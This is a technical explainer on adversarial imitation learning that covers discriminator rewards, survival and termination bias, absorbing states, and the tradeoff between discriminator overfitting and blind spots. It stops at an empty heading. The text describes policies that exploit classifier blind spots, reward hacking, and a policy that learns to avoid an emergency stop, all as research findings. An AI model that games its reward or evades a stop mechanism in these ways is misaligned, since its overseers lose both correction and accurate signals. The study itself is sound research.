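# Overfitting and exploitation of discriminator rewards in adversarial imitation learning

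## How a classifier's output becomes the policy's reward

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train an agent, such as a robot or a simulated character, to behave like an expert. The designer supplies recordings of the expert instead of a formula for success. The methods use two neural networks, a policy and a discriminator. The policy receives the current state of the environment and chooses an action. The discriminator is a classifier that receives a state and an action and outputs D, the probability that the pair came from the expert and not from the policy. The policy's reward at each step depends on D, so behaviour that passes for the expert's gets more reward. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase its total reward.

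The best-known version is GAIL, from Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). Discriminator rewards are still used. *ADP* (2026) applies one to humanoid robot walking, and *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies one to language model reasoning. Discriminator rewards are attractive because demonstrating a behaviour is often far easier than writing down a reward for it. The drawback is that the policy optimizes the output of a trained classifier, and classifiers make mistakes.

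### Why copying actions drifts

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing one or more proficient agents. The data usually consist of state-action pairs, such as a robot's joint angles and the motor command the expert gave at that moment. The simplest way to use them is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state.

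In behavioral cloning, errors compound when the policy acts on its own predictions. A small error takes it to a state slightly off the expert's path. The demonstrations contain few such states, so the next prediction is worse and the policy moves further away. Santana (2025) describes this mechanism in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* as covariate shift, the usual term for a difference between the states the policy meets and those in its training data.

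*KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) studies imitation learning on a robotic version of the tabletop game Klask, in which two players steer magnetic pegs to push a ball into each other's goal. A policy cloned from 27 minutes of human play followed the ball, but its peg drifted to the walls of the board, where the human players' pegs did not go. Increasing a synthetic training set from 80,000 steps to 5 million raised the clone's fit to the expert's actions on held-out states (R², where 1 is perfect) from 0.44 to 0.67, but its goal difference stayed about 0.015 per episode below the expert's throughout. The researchers consider this pattern consistent with compounding errors, though they have not yet isolated the opponent's part in it.

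One remedy is to have the expert label the states that the policy actually visits, but the expert must then be available throughout training. Adversarial imitation needs only the original demonstrations. It lets the policy practise in the environment and compares occupancy measures, meaning how often the policy and the expert visit each state-action pair, with later steps discounted. A peg stuck at the wall shows up immediately in this comparison. On the harder of the nine simulated control tasks that Ho and Ermon tested, their method, GAIL, almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, whatever the number of demonstrations. On the simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert, while cloning never got past 60%. Cloning did better on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target.

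Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) report in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that, on most of the standard simulated tasks, GAIL needs as few as 200 expert steps but up to 25 million steps by the policy being trained.

### The training loop

GAIL repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs that it produces.
2. Train the discriminator on these pairs together with the expert's. Expert pairs carry the label 1 and policy pairs the label 0. The loss is cross-entropy, which is −ln D for an expert pair and −ln(1 − D) for a policy pair, so a confident mistake costs a great deal and a confident correct answer almost nothing.
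3. Hold the discriminator fixed and compute a reward from D for each pair that the policy visits. In GAIL the reward is −ln(1 − D).
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, so that actions followed by high total reward become more probable. Return to step 1.

Papers differ on how they label the classifier's two classes. Ho and Ermon labeled the policy 1 and the expert 0, but most current software does the reverse, as Santana notes. Switching the labels swaps D and 1 − D in every formula, where D is the classifier's output probability.

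In Santana's illustration of one pass, the discriminator scores an expert trajectory at 0.9 and one of the policy's at 0.3. After an update, the policy produces a trajectory that scores 0.7. The discriminator then trains on the new behaviour, and the score of that same trajectory drops to 0.5. In terms of GAIL's reward, the policy rises from 0.36 to 1.20 after its own update, then falls to 0.69 after the discriminator's, even though the policy has not changed in between.

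GAIL borrows this contest from generative adversarial networks, which *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced for producing images. In that setting, the discriminator's gradient goes directly to the generator and indicates how to change each pixel. In imitation learning, the environment stands between the two networks, so the discriminator affects the policy only through the reward, as *ADP* explains for its walking robots. The policy has to discover by trial and error what raises the reward.

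### What the best discriminator measures

Take one state-action pair, and write E for the expert's density there (its share of the expert's occupancy measure) and P for the policy's. If the discriminator sees equal amounts of data from both sides, training it amounts to maximizing

E · ln D + P · ln(1 − D)

summed over all pairs. Suppose that D can take any value at each pair independently. Then each term has its own maximum, where the derivative E/D − P/(1 − D) is zero, and that gives the best possible discriminator:

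D∗ = E / (E + P)

Goodfellow and colleagues proved this for generative networks, and the argument carries over unchanged. Since 1 − D∗ equals P / (E + P), dividing one by the other leaves D∗ / (1 − D∗) = E / P. Taking logarithms gives

ln D∗ − ln(1 − D∗) = ln(E / P)

The left-hand side is the discriminator's logit, its score before conversion to a probability. The logit of the best discriminator is therefore the log density ratio between expert and policy, plus a constant ln(N / M) if the training set has N expert pairs and M policy pairs. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into two steps, in which the discriminator estimates the ratio and a separate formula converts the ratio into a reward.

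The reward therefore depends on the current policy. Suppose the expert makes a certain move in a certain state 3% of the time. When the policy makes it 1% of the time, D∗ is 0.75 and the logit is 1.10. At 3%, D∗ is 0.5 and the logit is 0. At 6%, D∗ is one third and the logit is −0.69. The logit is positive when the policy makes the move less often than the expert and negative when it makes the move more often, even though the move itself is equally good in all three cases.

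Once the policy's occupancy measure matches the expert's, D∗ is 0.5 everywhere, so every state-action pair receives the same reward. For this reason, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward for later reuse.

However, a discriminator output near 0.5 is poor evidence that the policy matches the expert. If the match were perfect, the output D would be 0.5 and the cross-entropy loss would be ln 2, about 0.69. When Sohm and colleagues trained GAIL on their Klask robot's simulator, the loss was stable near 0.68, with 55–60% accuracy, but the agent played badly, hovering passively around the centre of the board. The researchers then varied only the distance between peg and ball. D always rose as the peg got closer to the ball, but only from 0.50 to 0.52, a range over which a reward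 of −ln(1 − D) varies by less than 0.05. They do not claim that this caused the failure, because the policy's commands were also up to five times as fast as the expert's, and the discriminator may have separated the two on speed alone. Either way, the researchers could not have told from the loss curve whether the policy had succeeded or the reward was uninformative.

The formula for D∗ also assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. With a finite set of demonstrations, the ratio is an estimate and can be far off.

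### The three common rewards

Designers mostly choose among three ways of turning D into a number. The table shows what each pays.

| D | Expert density : policy density | −ln(1 − D) | ln D | ln D − ln(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 : 99 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 : 1 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 99 : 1 | 4.61 | −0.01 | 4.60 |

GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D), is always positive, and ln D is always negative. The logit, ln D − ln(1 − D), is the sum of the other two and can take either sign. All three rise with D, so they rank any two single steps in the same order. But reinforcement learning adds up rewards over an episode, so the sign matters too. An extra step always raises the total under −ln(1 − D) and always lowers it under ln D. The usual fix is to add an artificial absorbing state at the end of each episode and learn a reward for it.

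The formulas also differ in where they are steep. Between D = 0.01 and D = 0.5, GAIL's reward rises by only 0.68 while ln D rises by 3.91; between 0.5 and 0.99, the two figures are reversed. Chirra and colleagues interpret this as a difference in incentives. GAIL's formula rewards the policy for taking up behaviour that it shows less often than the expert, ln D penalizes it for behaviour that it shows more often, and the logit does both equally. Early in training, when D is near zero almost everywhere, −ln(1 − D) gives the policy hardly any guidance. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same flatness in image generation and recommended maximizing ln D at that stage.

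The best formula depends on the data. For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents. They found that the logit worked best with demonstrations from trained agents, while −ln(1 − D) worked best with human ones. A fourth formula, −logit(D) × exp(logit(D)), did much worse than the rest. They suspect its extreme values are the cause, which is plausible because the reward is about −455 at D = 0.99.

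The logit reward comes from AIRL, a method by Fu and colleagues that defines the discriminator as D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π), where f is a learned function and π is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. The logit is then f − ln π. Because the policy's probability enters separately, f still holds information when D is 0.5 everywhere and can provide a reusable reward.

### Three different failures

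A discriminator reward can fail because of its formula, because of how the discriminator fits the data, or because the policy exploits the discriminator's mistakes.

Reward bias comes from the formula that converts the discriminator's output into a reward. An always-positive reward favours long episodes because each extra step adds to the total, while an always-negative one favours short episodes because each extra step subtracts from it. Even the best possible discriminator doesn't remove this bias, since it comes from the reward's sign.

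A discriminator overfits when it learns accidental details of the particular demonstrations rather than general features of expert behavior. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes one way this happens. Early in training, only the expert succeeds at the task, so the discriminator can use success to tell the expert from the policy. Later the policy succeeds too, but its successes are still labeled 0, so the discriminator can reduce its loss only by picking up irrelevant quirks of the demonstrations. Good episodes may then earn as little reward as bad ones, which leaves the policy no useful signal to learn from.

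A policy can exploit the classifier only if some behaviour differs from the expert's in a way that matters but still scores as expert. The policy can then increase its reward without imitating the expert any better. Similarly, a shop that checks banknotes only under an ultraviolet lamp will accept blank paper that glows correctly, so a forger who notices has no reason to print the portrait. A policy can also exploit the reward formula by prolonging its episodes to collect more positive reward.

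In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) treat overfitting and exploitation as opposite errors. Overfitting gives good behaviour too little reward, while exploitation gives bad behaviour too much. The designer notices overfitting because training stalls, but during exploitation the reward curve rises and looks healthy. Fixing a stalled run therefore doesn't show whether the policy can exploit the reward.

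### Why the policy finds errors that a test set misses

The test set for an ordinary classifier is chosen without regard to the classifier's mistakes, so a classifier that rarely errs scores well. During policy training, the samples shift towards behaviour the classifier scores highly, because each update makes that behaviour more frequent.

Suppose that 999 in 1,000 of a policy's steps are plainly wrong and the discriminator gives them D = 0.01. The remaining step falls in a blind spot, where D = 0.99. The discriminator is 99.9% accurate on this data, but GAIL's formula gives the blind-spot step a reward of 4.61, more than 450 times the 0.01 that each other step receives. Reinforcement learning therefore shifts the policy towards the blind spot. If the discriminator stays fixed, the policy will end up spending most of its time there, and the discriminator will misclassify nearly all of the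 policy's steps.

The policy also has many chances to come across such a spot. Kostrikov and colleagues report that it may take 25 million steps against a discriminator that has seen only 200 expert steps. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof leaves D undefined wherever neither the expert nor the policy has data. A neural network still outputs a number there, but no training example constrains it.

Roboticists have seen policies exploit a simpler relative of the discriminator, a classifier that recognizes whether a task is complete and rewards the policy accordingly. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for robot learning, warns of "adversarial" states that the classifier wrongly scores as success. According to *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), how much the policy exploits the classifier depends strongly on the negative examples, and a classifier trained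 once in advance avoids exploitation only if those examples cover the entire state space. Collecting that many examples is impossible for a real robot.

GAIL collects new negative examples in each round, so when the policy moves into one of the discriminator's blind spots, the next round labels its behavior there 0 and lowers D. This correction is only as fast as the discriminator's training. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that a single discriminator update per policy step leaves the reward noisy and open to hacking. If the designer freezes the discriminator and trains a new policy on its output, its blind spots go uncorrected throughout that policy's training.

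## Episode endings and the sign of the reward

An episode can end because the robot falls, reaches its goal or runs out of time. Reinforcement learning software normally counts no reward after that point, which is equivalent to giving a reward of zero at every later step. As a result, the formula that turns D into a reward can make the policy prefer long or short episodes before the discriminator has learned anything.

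### Why a reward of zero is not neutral

Most reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts the total future reward from a given state. For each step, the critic's training target is

r + γ · V(next state)

where r is the reward for the step, V is the critic's own prediction and γ is the discount factor, usually about 0.99, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Using the critic's prediction inside its own target is known as bootstrapping. At the end of an episode there is no next state, so the software sets V to zero. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes the consequence: zero is too low a value for an ending if all rewards are positive, and too high if all are negative.

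A constant reward r on every future step is worth r / (1 − γ), or 100r when γ is 0.99. Suppose that the discriminator does not separate good behaviour from bad, so D is 0.5 for everything. Ending the episode is worth 0, while continuing forever is worth 69.3 under GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D), and −69.3 under ln D. The policy therefore has a strong incentive to prolong episodes under the first reward and to end them under the second, and neither incentive comes from the demonstrations. Training the discriminator changes the size of the rewards but not their sign.

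Kostrikov and colleagues show with a three-state example that survival bias, the pull towards longer episodes, can make a policy prefer a worse path than the expert's. The states are A, B and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from A to B and then to the goal. The policy goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and only then to the goal. The best possible discriminator compares how large a share of each side's steps every move makes up:

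| Move | Expert's share | Policy's share | D∗ | −ln(1 − D∗) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| B to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |
| B to A | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.99, the two paths return

expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 ≈ 1.78

with the loop: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 ≈ 2.44

The discriminator gives the step back to A the lowest possible reward, but the looping path still earns more than the expert's. For the expert's path to earn more, the reward for going from A to B would have to be below (1 − γ²)/γ times the reward for reaching the goal, or about 0.022, and it is more than thirty times that. Kostrikov and colleagues report these two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477 because they took base-10 logarithms, which leaves the ratio between the two paths' returns unchanged.

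Retraining the discriminator doesn't help much here. Exactly half the policy's steps go from A to B however often it loops, so D∗ for that step stays at 0.5 and each loop earns another 0.693. The reward for finishing rises as finishing becomes rarer, but after k loops it is only ln(k + 2), while looping forever returns about 35.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, generalize the argument. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward for every expert action and zero for any other. A policy can then follow the expert until just before the end and alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. This gives a higher return than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.618. At γ = 0.99, the return from alternating is about 50 times the reward for the expert's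 last step.

Termination bias is the opposite pull, towards shorter episodes. Suppose a walking robot receives a reward of ln D at each step, and its episode ends when it falls. If it walks so well that D is 0.5 at every step, it receives −0.693 per step, or about −69 over 100 steps. If it falls immediately, in a way so unlike the expert that D is 0.01, it receives −4.6 once and nothing afterwards. Falling therefore gives the higher return, even though the discriminator has scored both behaviours correctly.

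### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

In both examples the discriminator has no say over what follows the ending. Kostrikov and colleagues change this in discriminator-actor-critic (DAC), a method that also reuses old policy data. DAC adds one number to every state, an indicator that is 0 during the episode. When an episode ends, the software adds a step into an absorbing state, where the indicator is 1 and every other input is 0, and a further step from that state to itself. It does the same to the expert's demonstrations. The discriminator trains on these extra steps along with the others, and the policy receives the resulting reward in the absorbing state as it would anywhere else. The return from the last real step becomes

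r + γ · r(absorbing) / (1 − γ)

instead of r alone.

When episodes continue in an absorbing state that also receives rewards, the sign of the reward formula alone no longer matters. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c / (1 − γ) to the return of every episode, short or long, so it cannot change which behaviour is best. If D is 0.5 everywhere, including the absorbing state, all behaviour earns the same return.

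In the walking example, the expert keeps walking, so its data contain no absorbing states, while the data from a policy that falls contain many. If D is 0.01 in those states, falling at once now gives a reward of −4.6 on that step and every later one, for a return of about −460, against −69 for walking. The preference in the three-state example also reverses. With one absorbing step added to each path, D∗ is about 0.45 for the move from A to B and 0.625 for both the final move and the absorbing state. Under −ln(1 − D), the expert's path then returns about 97.7 and the looping path about 96.4, because the expert's path starts collecting the absorbing reward sooner.

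The correction also depends on the length of the policy's episodes. DAC adds one transition from the absorbing state to itself per episode, so these transitions make up a larger share of short episodes. If the expert's episodes last 100 steps and the policy's last 10, the best discriminator's logit in the absorbing state is ln(11/101), or −2.2, which penalizes ending early. If the policy's episodes last 1,000 steps, the logit is +2.3, which rewards ending sooner.

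Kostrikov and colleagues tried putting the formula for the terminal return directly into the critic's target and found it much less stable than letting the critic learn the absorbing state's value by bootstrapping. They don't say why, but the factor γ / (1 − γ) is a likely reason. At γ = 0.99 it is 99, so a shift of 0.1 in the discriminator's reward for one state immediately moves the target by almost 10. With bootstrapping, the same shift reaches the critic gradually.

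Work with steadier rewards fits this explanation. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) trains the critic directly towards two fixed reward levels, one for expert data and one for policy data, and uses the closed form successfully. In its test task, a point has to reach the centre of a board without touching a zone that ends the episode. LS-IQ reached the centre reliably, while an earlier method that valued endings at zero did not. *RAPID* (2025), which applies LS-IQ to fast drone flight, reports the opposite result from DAC. Its episodes often end, either at the goal or in a collision. Training became more stable once the researchers computed the absorbing value directly and kept bootstrapping for ordinary states. The better choice therefore seems to depend on how much the reward changes during training.

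*RAPID* also shows that an absorbing reward can itself be wrong. With an upper reward level of 2, the drone received high rewards for reaching a terminal state even when it was dangerously close to obstacles. Lowering the upper level to 0 while keeping the lower level at −2 significantly improved obstacle avoidance. In effect, the researchers manually restored a bias against ending episodes because it suited the task.

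### A time limit is not an ending

Simulators usually stop an episode after a set number of steps, often 1,000. A robot that is still walking at step 1,000 has not fallen, and nothing about its state implies that its future is worth zero. DAC therefore adds absorbing states only after true endings. At a time limit, the software should keep bootstrapping, that is, use the critic's prediction for the last state as if the episode had continued. In a small grid world in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent that treated the limit as an ending did not learn the best policy for the task without a time limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes distinguishing time limits from true endings as standard practice.

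Marking time-limit stops as absorbing states weakens the penalty for falling. Suppose the expert's walks all stop at a limit of 1,000 steps and the designer marks each stop as an absorbing state. The expert's data then contains absorbing states, so for a policy that falls after 500 steps, the discriminator's logit in the absorbing state is only −0.69. Without the mistake, it would be strongly negative.

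*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) measures how much the end of an episode can teach a policy by itself. The researchers fine-tuned a policy while an expert could press an emergency stop, and set the reward for being stopped to zero. When they treated the stop as a true ending, the loss of future reward was enough to teach the policy to avoid it, and its success rate on the original task collapsed as a result. They solved this by treating the stop like a time limit.

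### How much of the score comes from the bias

Kostrikov and colleagues fixed an untrained discriminator at D = 0.5 and trained a policy on −ln(1 − D) in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The policy had no demonstrations and received a reward of 0.693 at every step. It scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and better than behavioural cloning. A good score in such a task is therefore weak evidence that the policy learned anything from the discriminator, and training with the same constant reward can serve as a control.

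The bias is just as strong when it works against the task. The same researchers collected demonstrations from people controlling a simulated arm in virtual reality to reach a block or push one block against another as quickly as possible. A policy trained with −ln(1 − D) and no absorbing states failed completely even when given 600 demonstrations, while DAC learned the tasks quickly.

Orsini and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. In five of their ten tasks, better behaviour tends to make episodes longer, because an episode stops when the robot falls or the simulated hand drops its pen. They chose the other settings at random and compared the 95th percentile of performance for each formula, which approximates the best result a designer would get from trying about 13 configurations. Without absorbing states, GAIL's formula, −ln(1 − D), did much better than the others on these five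 tasks. With absorbing states, its advantage disappeared. Most of its apparent superiority on these tasks therefore came from rewarding longer episodes, which happened to suit them.

The remaining differences were smaller. With demonstrations from trained agents, ln D was only slightly worse than the logit, while GAIL's formula fell behind on the humanoid and pen tasks. GAIL's formula still led with human demonstrations, which were available for the door-opening and nail-hammering tasks.

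Orsini and colleagues suspect that the policy cannot match the human data exactly, because the people could stop when they judged the task complete, while the policy's episodes always lasted 200 steps. With an ideal discriminator, maximizing the logit minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from policy to expert, a measure of mismatch that becomes infinite if the policy ever does something the expert never does. GAIL's formula corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed ln 2. A bounded penalty may work better when some mismatch is unavoidable. This explanation is only a reasonable guess, since the evidence comes from two tasks.

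### Rewards of both signs

A simpler idea is to leave the environment unchanged and use a reward formula that can be positive or negative. Jena and colleagues call such rewards neutral and recommend the logit. If a perfect discriminator gives +R for an expert action and −R for any other, their looping policy loses on each wrong step what it gains on the next right one. Looping forever is then worth about −R/2, while finishing is worth +R. Ending early with a wrong action is also worse than completing the expert's path.

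They tested this in five grid worlds, with 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, it can also end in failure, when the agent opens the wrong door, opens two doors in the wrong order, or steps into lava. The table gives the share of episodes in which the trained policy completed the task.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
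|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ln D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| ln D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Logit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

GAIL's reward formula failed in every task, and its episodes always ran to the time limit. A constant negative reward solved the Empty task without any demonstrations, because the policy could stop losing reward only by reaching the goal. In GoToDoor, the same constant reward led the policy to open the nearest door, which was sometimes the right one.

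DAC's results reveal a weakness of the absorbing state. Every episode ending leads to the same absorbing state, with all other inputs set to zero, so the discriminator cannot tell from it whether the agent opened the right door or the wrong one. The expert's episodes all end, so the absorbing state scores well, and at γ = 0.99 its repeated reward adds up to 99 times its value for a single step. This total may outweigh a low reward for the one wrong step before it. Jena and colleagues did not try the obvious extension of using separate indicators for different endings. They also used their own version of DAC, without the reuse of old data, and trained only three policies per method, so the exact figures are less reliable than the pattern.

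The logit does much worse on tasks where episodes can end early. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on six control tasks, using plain GAIL and five expert trajectories. On a scale where the expert scores about 1, the logit scored 1.11 on HalfCheetah and 0.91 on Reacher, where episodes practically never end early. On Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, where a bad posture ends the episode, the logit and ln D both scored 0.01 or less. GAIL's formula scored between 0.91 and 1.10 on all five of these tasks.

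The five tasks Wang tested can hardly reveal survival bias as a problem, because three of them mostly require the policy to stay upright, and in the other two the policy cannot change the length of the episode. They therefore give little support to Wang's conclusion that survival bias may be less widespread than people think. The results do show that a reward that can be either positive or negative can still have a termination bias.

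The cause lies early in training, when the discriminator easily recognizes the untrained policy. D is then near 0.01 for almost everything the policy does, so the logit reward is about −4.6 per step. A policy that stays up for 100 steps gets a total reward of about −460, while one that falls on the first step gets only −4.6. Kostrikov and colleagues found that agents trained with AIRL, the method that the logit reward comes from, learned to end episodes early instead of imitating the expert, and that training became unstable. Jena and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes a policy that can already collect the positive rewards on the expert's path.

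Even with an ideal discriminator, the average reward is negative until the policy matches the expert perfectly. Averaged over the policy's own steps, the logit, ln(E / P), equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Individual steps can earn a positive reward, but the negative average favors ending the episode early when the policy can easily do so. The grid worlds had fewer easy ways to end an episode, because an agent first had to find a door, the lava or the goal, and the demonstrations were only about ten steps long. This probably explains why the logit succeeded there.

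The reinforcement learning algorithm also matters. On a two-legged walking task, Wang's policies trained with the logit reward did poorly with PPO, which learns only from recent data, and very well with TD3, which reuses old data. A designer who chooses the logit reward without absorbing states therefore relies on the policy to get through the early phase of training, which some policies do.

### Searching for a better formula

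Chirra and colleagues left the choice of formula to an automated search. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, combined existing formulas into new ones, written as code. For each candidate, the researchers trained a policy on a simplified version of the video game Space Invaders and measured how far its behaviour was from the expert's. After 200 candidates and three hours, the best formula was

r = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1)

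where x is the logit and sigmoid(x) is D. On the game used for the search, it reduced the distance to the expert by 20% compared with GAIL's formula and raised the score by 12.5%. It also did better than the existing formulas on two other games, and on most measures in simulated robot control.

The reward always lies between 0 and 1. At x = −2, which the researchers associate with nearly random behaviour, it is 0.002, less than 1% of its value at x = 0. A policy therefore gains almost nothing by prolonging an episode with bad behaviour. GAIL's formula gives 0.127 at x = −2, which is 18% of its value at x = 0.

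An agent can still gain by prolonging an episode with mediocre behaviour, because the reward is never negative. In the three-state example, the searched formula gives a reward of 0.25 for going from A to B and 0.53 for reaching the goal. The expert's path returns about 0.78 and the looping path 1.01. Space Invaders would not have exposed this flaw, because its player needs to survive. The formula's advantage over GAIL also varied with the discriminator's regularization. Averaged over three games, the formula scored 0.85 to GAIL's 0.73 with a gradient penalty, but 0.80 to GAIL's 0.85 with no regularization.

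Other designers choose bounded positive rewards by hand. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds a reward for natural movement to a separate task reward. The movement reward is proportional to max(0, 1 − (d − 1)²/4), where d is the discriminator's raw output, not a probability. It peaks at d = 1 and is zero at d = −1, but at d = 0 the robot still receives 75% of the maximum. This rewards the robot for continuing the episode, which suits a robot that has to stay upright.

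A positive reward can fail even when its range is bounded. Wang also tried e to the power of D, which lies between 1 and 2.7. It failed on Ant and reached only 0.24 on Walker2d, whereas D itself, which is between 0 and 1, matched the expert on both. Wang suspects that early learning suffers because even obviously wrong behaviour earns a reward of at least 1.

### Fixing the length of every episode

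The designer can make all episodes equally long by letting the simulation run until the time limit, even after a fall or a success. The policy then cannot gain by prolonging or shortening episodes, and adding a constant to the reward changes every return by the same amount.

The developers of imitation, an open-source software library for imitation learning, recommend fixed-length episodes for all evaluations. They argue that conditions for ending an episode early have to be designed by hand and reveal part of the solution to the algorithm. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole and the episode ends when the pole falls, an algorithm can succeed by learning only the sign of the reward. Absorbing states correct the bias of particular reward formulas so that all algorithms can exploit this information equally well, but they don't remove the information. By default, the library stops with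 an error if a user tries to train GAIL or AIRL on episodes of varying length. Its developers accept such episodes when the ending condition is trivial and the task is hard, such as when a robot may fall while solving a Rubik's cube, provided that the user discloses the exception.

With fixed-length episodes, the policy spends much of its practice in situations it can no longer recover from. Chirra and colleagues fixed their robot-control episodes at 1,000 steps but abandoned this for the video games, where fixing the length made performance significantly worse. In those games, the logit and ln D rewards did poorly, probably because the policies ended their episodes early. Fixed lengths are also hard to use on a physical robot, which cannot simply carry on after falling or breaking something.

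### Choosing a formula

A designer who can fix the length of every episode should do so, at least for evaluation, and can then use the logit for demonstrations from trained agents and try −ln(1 − D) first for human ones. If episodes have to end, the designer should choose the formula in the same way and add absorbing states to both the demonstrations and the policy's data, but only after true endings. The critic should learn the absorbing value by bootstrapping, though the closed form is worth testing if the rewards are bounded and steady. Where an episode can end in success or failure, the designer should count the two separately during training and compare DAC with the plain logit, since a single absorbing state can hide the difference between them. Without absorbing states, an always-positive reward is defensible when survival is the goal, and an always-negative one is defensible when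 an episode can end only in success. In both cases the designer has written part of the task into the reward by hand and should not credit the discriminator with the result.

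## Why few demonstrations force a choice between overfitting and blind spots

Reward formulas and absorbing states only determine how the discriminator's output, D, turns into a return. The discriminator must still learn an accurate D, sometimes from only 200 expert steps, and apply it to millions of policy steps that all differ slightly from those. A very flexible discriminator can separate the expert steps from everything else, including good imitation. A restricted one has to give similar behaviour similar scores, which lets it generalize but prevents it from detecting some differences. A toy discriminator at each extreme shows how the reward fails.

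### A lookup table rejects everything new

Suppose the discriminator is a table with one adjustable entry, D, for every state-action pair, and every entry starts at 0. Training raises D to 1 for the pairs in the demonstrations. A robot with continuous joint angles and motor commands almost never reproduces a recorded pair exactly, so all the policy's pairs keep D = 0, and the discriminator's loss is zero, the lowest possible value.

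If the discriminator outputs D = 0 for everything the policy does, GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D), is 0 at every step. A walk that deviates from the expert's by a millimetre gets the same reward as lying on the floor. If the reward is ln D instead, it is minus infinity, or −9.2 in software that keeps D from falling below 0.0001, and is again the same for all behaviour. When episodes have a fixed length, a constant reward gives the policy nothing to learn from.

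The table also gives D = 0 to a new recording of the same expert. A designer can therefore detect this failure by holding back a few demonstrations from training and checking whether they score like the training demonstrations or like the policy's trajectories. Neural networks can memorize similarly, for instance by learning where the blocks lay in each recording of a stacking task.

A lookup table works well when the data cover its entries. In a small grid world, the expert and the policy visit the same few hundred pairs many times, so each entry receives both labels and settles near the ideal value, E / (E + P). The table fails when there are far more possible pairs than recorded steps, which is true for almost any robot.

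### A linear score misses a wrong gait

At the other extreme, suppose the discriminator sees only the walking speed v, and its logit is a + b·v. The expert always walks at 1 m/s. The policy alternates between standing still and lurching forward at 2 m/s, with equal time at each speed. With equal amounts of data from both sides, the discriminator's loss is

ln(1 + e^−(a+b)) + ½ ln(1 + e^a) + ½ ln(1 + e^(a+2b))

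The first term comes from the expert and the other two from the policy. The function ln(1 + e^x) curves upwards, so the policy's two terms add up to at least ln(1 + e^(a+b)), with equality only if b = 0. The total is then smallest when a + b = 0, so the best fit is a = b = 0, which gives D = 0.5 at every speed.

The lurching policy receives a reward of 0.69 per step under GAIL's formula, the same as it would for walking like the expert. Retraining the discriminator on new samples or adding more demonstrations does not help, because the policy and the expert both average 1 m/s. Holding back some demonstrations does not reveal the problem either, since they score the same as the ones used for training.

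Adding v² as a second input removes this blind spot. By symmetry, the best logit then has the form a − k(v − 1)², where k sets how steeply the score falls as the speed moves away from 1 m/s. The table shows the D that the policy receives from the best discriminator under different limits on k. The last column shows D for a much better policy, which alternates between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s, after the discriminator has trained on it.

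| Largest allowed k | D when alternating 0 and 2 m/s | D when alternating 0.9 and 1.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 0.48 |
| no limit | 0 | 0 |

With no limit on k, the discriminator behaves like the lookup table and scores the nearly correct policy as low as the lurching one. With a limit of 0.1, it detects the lurching but hardly penalizes it. Blind spots can therefore be partial, and the best limit depends on how large the remaining errors are. It also depends on the data, since human demonstrations tend to need more regularization than those from trained agents.

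### Perfect separation without overlap

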